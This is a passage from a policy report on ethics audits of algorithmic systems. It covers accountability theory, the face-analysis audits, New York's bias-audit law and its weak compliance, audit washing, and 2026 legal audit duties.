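Most ethics audits based on interviews and documents could support limited assurance at best. The level may also differ between parts of an audit. Auditors who have recalculated every shortlisting rate but only asked managers about appeals could give reasonable assurance on the rates and limited assurance on the appeals. Both levels normally apply to a stated date or period, so neither supports the third premise. More detailed testing also cannot provide reasonable assurance on a contested moral judgement.

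### Why one failure can outweigh many passes

An audit can refute some claims much more easily than it can prove them. A single documented case refutes the claim that a tool never rejects a qualified applicant because of a disability, but no number of correct decisions proves it, because the tool might wrongly reject the next applicant. Even if the tool makes no errors in 300 test cases, its failure rate could still be about 1%.

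The asymmetry applies fully only to claims that allow no exceptions. If a company says that its tool rejects older and younger applicants at similar rates, one unfair rejection does not refute the claim, and auditors need enough cases to show a difference between the groups. They should also confirm that a failure is real, since the tester may have entered the wrong data. If the company repairs the fault, the failure still refutes its claim about the old version, and the new version needs its own test.

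Rathenau Instituut's *Non discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022), a report to the Dutch parliament, says that investigators can detect discrimination by systems that learn from data but can't completely rule it out. One reason is that a system can discriminate indirectly, without using a characteristic such as ethnicity, if it uses other facts about a person that are correlated with it.

The number of possible groups adds to the difficulty. De Zwart warned Amsterdam that a model corrected for nationality might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Four yes-or-no characteristics, such as gender, parenthood, Dutch nationality and being under 40, would divide the pilot's 1,600 applications into 16 groups averaging 100 applications. If the model had flagged 7% of applications, as caseworkers did, each group would have had about seven flags, perhaps four of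 them wrong, and one more mistake would have raised a group's error rate by a quarter. Ten characteristics would produce 1,024 groups averaging fewer than two applications.

A city that demands certainty will therefore reject every model. It would have to reject its caseworkers too, yet Amsterdam returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected to the decision on these grounds. A better test would have been whether the model was fairer or more useful than the caseworkers by enough to justify the remaining risk. De Zwart made a similar argument in advising the city, saying that nobody had shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. If Lighthouse Reports is right that the model was hardly better at finding faulty applications, the city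 had reason enough to stop.

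## From findings to accountability

Amsterdam's Participation Council called for an end to the welfare model in 2022, and an outside adviser thought the idea was bad. Neither had the power to stop it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, did. Ethics auditors are usually in the council's position. They can find a problem and describe it well, but someone else has to hold the auditee accountable.

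### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, gives a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). On his definition, one party, the actor, owes another, the forum, an account of what it did and why. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may suffer consequences as a result. Bovens was writing about European government, but the definition also works for a company that sells hiring software. Its forum might be a regulator, a court, a parliament or even a journalist.

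Bovens divides the definition into seven elements. An audit supplies only some of them.

| Element | What an audit supplies | What someone else must supply |
|---|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | The name of the auditee | A specific body that receives the findings |
| An obligation | Nothing, unless the auditee has bound itself | A law, a contract or a public promise |
| Explanation and justification | Facts that call for an explanation | The auditee's reasons |
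| Conduct | Evidence of what the auditee did | Access to that evidence |
| Questions | Better questions to ask | The power to demand answers |
| Judgement | An opinion on whether the system meets the criteria | A decision on whether the conduct was acceptable |
| Possible consequences | Sometimes bad publicity | Fines, court orders, lost contracts or a ban |

The last element, possible consequences, is the most disputed. Some scholars think that reporting, explaining and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, because without possible consequences the actor is only providing information. The forum need not actually punish anyone, and the consequences can be informal, such as having to explain a failure on television. They can also come from a third body. For example, national audit offices can expose waste but usually can't make a ministry stop it, so they rely on parliament to put pressure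 on the minister. An ethics auditor without any power to punish can work in the same way if someone else can put pressure on the audited organisation.

By this definition, neither publishing an audit nor consulting the people affected before launch makes a company accountable, though both can be valuable. A published report is addressed to everyone, so nobody in particular has to read it or ask about it. People consulted before launch are contributing to a decision the company hasn't made yet, so the company can't yet answer for it.

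Voluntary audits are a harder case for Bovens's definition of accountability. He allows that an actor can impose the obligation to give an account on itself, as in a voluntary audit, but he also says the actor must not be free to give whatever account it likes. A company that can narrow an audit or shelve the report seems to have that freedom. A voluntary audit fits the definition better if the company has given up some control in advance, as pymetrics did by signing a contract that let its auditors publish.

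Diakopoulos points out that a company with grounds to attack an audit's methods can more easily dispute what the findings mean for its own accountability. For example, if the company can argue that the sample was too small, it may never have to explain why its tool rejected the people in the sample.

### The face-analysis companies

The best-known evidence that an audit can change what companies do is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of face-analysis products. In 2017 they tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, classified the gender of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products made most of their mistakes on women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to the companies and published them in February 2018, naming the companies.

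That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three products again. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. *Actionable Auditing*, their paper of January 2019, gives these error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Product | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
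| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had improved, most of all on darker-skinned women, the group it had singled out. The two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, did worse than any of them. This looks like an effect of the audit, but the comparison has weaknesses. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might also have been improving from an even lower starting point. The named companies knew which photographs the researchers had used and could have tuned their products to similar ones. Results for darker-skinned women also had the most room to improve.

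The audit influenced others besides the companies. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US standards institute NIST had tested face recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and that the audit helped to change this and informed an industry standard. The paper credits outside audits in general with contributing to lawsuits, congressional hearings and companies' voluntary pauses in selling some products. Raji also co-wrote the audit, so this is partly an assessment of her own work, but the events are public.

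No law obliged IBM or Microsoft to respond, but they had customers, competitors and reporters to worry about. The fault was also embarrassing, easy to measure and possible to fix without giving up the product. An auditor who concluded that nobody should sell face analysis to the police would have far less reason to expect companies to act, because they would have to give up those sales.

Facebook's civil rights audit achieved less. Under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, the company commissioned it in 2018 from a team led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. Their 89-page final report, published in July 2020, was often scathing, and independent enough to embarrass the company that had paid for it. But the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) notes that nothing required Facebook to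 act on it. Rashad Robinson, who led one of the groups that had pressed for the audit, called it "a road map without a vehicle". Facebook hired a senior civil rights official and promised to adopt more of the proposals, though not all of them.

### New York's bias audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to have certain automated hiring and promotion tools audited. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an independent auditor must calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity every year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city that it uses the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

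The law sets no pass mark. If an auditor finds an impact ratio of 0.4, half the usual guideline of 0.8, the employer can post the figure and keep using the tool under this law. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and the duties fall on employers, not on the vendors who build the tools and hold much of the data. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't generally have to offer one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

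Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to them. The rules cover a tool if its score is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can override the other factors. An employer that gives the score a weight of 40%, and experience and an interview 30% each, needs an audit. Another employer could use the same tool, weight all three equally and not need one, although the tool may be just as unfair to its applicants.

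*Null Compliance* (2024) reports how many employers had complied a few months after the law took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
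| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The missing documents don't prove that the other employers were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might have hidden the report deep in its website. Some might have sent notices by email. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. When they emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One employer said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law had changed its conduct without anyone learning whether its tools were biased.

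Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, a surprisingly good result. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The clients' lawyers may have had good reason to object, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination.

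An invented example shows how misleading selective publication can be. Suppose 200 employers have their tools audited and half of the tools fall below 0.8. If employers published 20% of the good results and 1% of the bad ones, the public would see 20 good audits and one bad one. About 95% of the published audits would be good, compared with half of all audits. The real publication rates are unknown, so nobody can use the published audits to work out how biased New York's hiring tools are.

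The companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. It concludes that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers also read the 46 comments the city received on its final draft rules. Labour organisations were poorly represented, so job applicants had little say in how the law would protect them.

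More audits became public later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by early November 2024. The reports are useful to researchers, but they don't show how many audits remain unpublished.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, but the New York State Comptroller concluded in a December 2025 audit that its enforcement was ineffective. According to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, and it handled complaints inadequately. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Potential problems are not proven violations, but a few debatable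 cases could not explain so large a difference.

Much like the audit offices that Bovens describes, the Comptroller's office could expose the weak enforcement but could not itself fine employers. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department responded by committing to most of the review's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells the bias audits that the law requires and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

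The department has since become more active overall. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients from 17 November, describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws. These changes should make it riskier to ignore the audit law. But even perfect enforcement would only ensure that employers publish their ratios, because the law does not require employers to improve them.

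### Audit washing

Audit washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look acceptable. The German Marshall Fund compares it to greenwashing, in which a company uses trivial or cosmetic steps to gain a reputation for protecting the environment.

HireVue's use of ORCAA's document-based audit is the standard example of audit washing. ORCAA found that one assessment met the legal standard for non-discrimination, and it discussed possible improvements with staff and outsiders. Brookings stresses that the audit was not representative of HireVue's models and did not cover the types most likely to be biased. Those limits are serious, but ORCAA had stated them. The audit washing came afterwards, through HireVue's misleading press release and the nondisclosure agreement.

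A narrow audit therefore becomes audit washing only when the company claims more than the audit supports. HireVue could fairly have said, "An outside firm read our documents on one assessment and found that it met the legal standard." Few marketing departments would approve that statement, since it might lead customers to ask about the other assessments.

An accurate claim can still mislead people about what matters. Clearview AI, the facial recognition company, advertised its system as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method devised by the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if the figure was right, it did not address the main complaint, that the company collected photographs without consent, and better accuracy arguably made that complaint more serious.

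Outside checks ordered by a regulator can also go wrong. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires companies that have violated people's privacy to commission outside assessments. The German Marshall Fund describes one that checked Google against the company's own goals and suggested it was complying perfectly, although courts had ruled against some of its services during the same period.

Brookings gives the HireVue audit some credit. The audit made slightly more information public than a private review would have, and the conversations it involved may have improved the product. If critics attack every limited audit, companies may decide it is safer to have none. It would be better to let companies publish limited audits and to punish false claims about them. Ordinary laws on misleading advertising might be enough for that.

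### When audits produce comfort

In audit washing, a company overstates what an audit found. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that even if everyone is honest, audits can comfort people without giving them control. He thought this was true of much of the auditing in Britain, which had grown hugely during the 1980s and early 1990s in hospitals, universities and local government as well as in business.

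Power argues that auditors can't watch everything a hospital does, so they check whether it has systems for checking itself. He calls this the "control of control". The hospital responds by producing the records that auditors look for. In some organisations the records stop reflecting the real work, and in others the staff change the work to suit the records. Either way, the auditors find a well-documented system and outsiders feel reassured. When a scandal shows that the reassurance was unfounded, people demand more audits, so auditing can grow because of its failures.

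Parts of this description fit ethics audits of AI well. AstraZeneca's auditors examined procedures without testing any models, and some staff worried that preparing for the audit had become the goal. Test reports from five DNA laboratories could satisfy a standard without serving its purpose.

But auditing doesn't inevitably produce comfort, because audits of the same thing can have very different effects under different rules. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence of this, since the new system made auditors more honest and plants cleaner. Raji, Xu and colleagues collect similar evidence from other fields. For example, food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and in a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Critics of auditing also have to propose an alternative, and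 for most AI systems the realistic one at present is to trust the company.

The reply shows that audits can produce control, but not that most of them do. Power's argument is strongest against audits that examine only procedures, and weaker against those that measure a system's effects on people and remeasure them later. A reader can check whether an audit provides more than comfort by asking whether a bad result would have had any consequences.

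### Legal duties in late 2026

Other laws besides New York's now require someone to check an AI system, but few of these laws call for much ethical judgement.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool. The assessment covers matters like data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries it out itself, so it is a first-party audit in this report's terms. The provider must also decide whether the remaining risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights are acceptable, which is a moral judgement by an interested party. These rules were originally due to apply to hiring tools from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such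 as medical devices.

Of the current laws, the Digital Services Act comes closest to Bovens's definition of accountability. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, by an auditor they choose and pay. Among other things, the auditor checks how the platform has dealt with risks to fundamental rights, elections, children and people's well-being. The platform's measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", a standard that requires judgment as well as calculation. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month to adopt the recommendations or explain in writing why it will not. It must later publish the audit and its response. The maximum fine for violating the Act is 6% of the platform's worldwide annual turnover.

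Recent US state laws concentrate on the most advanced AI models. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) describes laws that its own experts helped to shape. Illinois now requires developers of these models to assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to have annual independent audits, with rules on access and publication. California will instead set standards for auditors and keep a register of them, and Virginia has told a commission to recommend a system for licensing them.

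California's law bars anyone not on its register from offering or conducting an AI audit, but scholars have not agreed on what an audit is. If officials read the word as broadly as many researchers do, the ban might have the unwelcome side effect of covering a journalist who tests a risk score or a student who tests a chatbot.

The White House and several large AI companies released an accord on 29 September 2026. The companies are to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work, while an independent committee of the board oversees the findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells such assessments and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but her objection is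 sound because two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

| Rule | Who examines what | Ethical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| New York's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor calculates a hiring tool's impact ratios | None |
| EU AI Act | Usually the provider checks its own high-risk system | Some, about acceptable risks to people's rights |
| Digital Services Act | An auditor hired by the platform checks how it meets its duties | Some, about whether its measures are reasonable |
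| Illinois's law | An independent auditor checks a developer of advanced models | Little beyond safety |
| White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators check safety controls | Little beyond safety |

Safety is also an ethical matter, because deciding how much risk of a catastrophe is tolerable takes moral judgement. But an auditor can check whether a company follows its safety plan without making that judgement. None of these rules requires an auditor to ask whether a system's purpose justifies its use. The AI Act settles that question in a few cases, for example by banning certain kinds of social scoring, and otherwise leaves it open.

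The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives lawmakers one reason to be modest: it remains very difficult to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. But lawmakers have required safety tests despite the same difficulty.

### What would give findings consequences

Suppose auditors find that a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants who use screen readers, because its video interview times out. The finding could lead to a repair within a week, or it could be filed and ignored. Five conditions would make a prompt repair more likely.

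The first is publication. Raji, Xu and colleagues propose a public register with at least a summary of every audit, so that companies cannot publish only the flattering ones. Companies would have to register each audit when it starts. Otherwise, they could leave one out without anyone noticing. Publication has drawbacks, and evidence of its benefits in other fields is mixed. One study found that publishing food inspection results improved businesses' compliance, but others found no benefit. Financial regulation offers a compromise, which is to keep some faults private for a while. The body that oversees US auditors does not publish certain weaknesses if the audit firm fixes them within 12 months. A year would be too long for the hiring tool, because applicants would keep losing jobs in the meantime.

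The company should also have to respond to the findings. The Digital Services Act offers a workable model, in which the company either makes the recommended change or explains in writing why it won't. This suits ethical findings particularly well because a company may have a good reason to reject an auditor's view of fairness. Having to give that reason exposes it to criticism without making the auditor's view binding.

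Affected people need to know that a system has assessed them. Publishing audit reports on websites was a poor way to tell them in New York. The students looking for these reports clicked through an average of 19 pages on each website and often found nothing. Only 31% of the documents they identified as audit reports were audit reports. The reports they did find explained too little to help anyone decide whether to apply. A sentence in the rejection email, such as "Software scored your video interview, and you can ask a person to review it", would reach affected people when they could use it.

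A notice is of little use to people who have nowhere to complain. Regulators can use complaints to decide where to look, and in one study, complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of the homes' next inspections. But people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about some problems, such as bad streets. A regulator that investigated only complaints might neglect the people a tool treats worst, so it should also check some companies at random.

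Finally, sanctions must be large and likely enough to matter. The highest daily fine under New York's law would total $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. If an employer's chance of being caught were one in 17, roughly the department's detection rate relative to the Comptroller's, the expected fine would be about $32,000. An employer with a bad audit might well prefer that to publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. The city could raise the fines, but it could also make disclosure less risky, for example by waiving its own penalties for employers that publish a bad result and fix the tool by a deadline. Rejected applicants should keep their right to sue, since they had no part in that arrangement.

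Sanctions are hardest to justify when a finding rests on a contested moral view. A regulator can fine the vendor for ignoring the screen reader problem, because the law protects disabled applicants and the fault is easy to demonstrate. It would have a weaker case for fining an employer for giving extra points to applicants from poor districts, or for refusing to. In such cases the regulator could punish a company for hiding the policy or refusing to explain it, and let legislators decide whether to forbid the policy.
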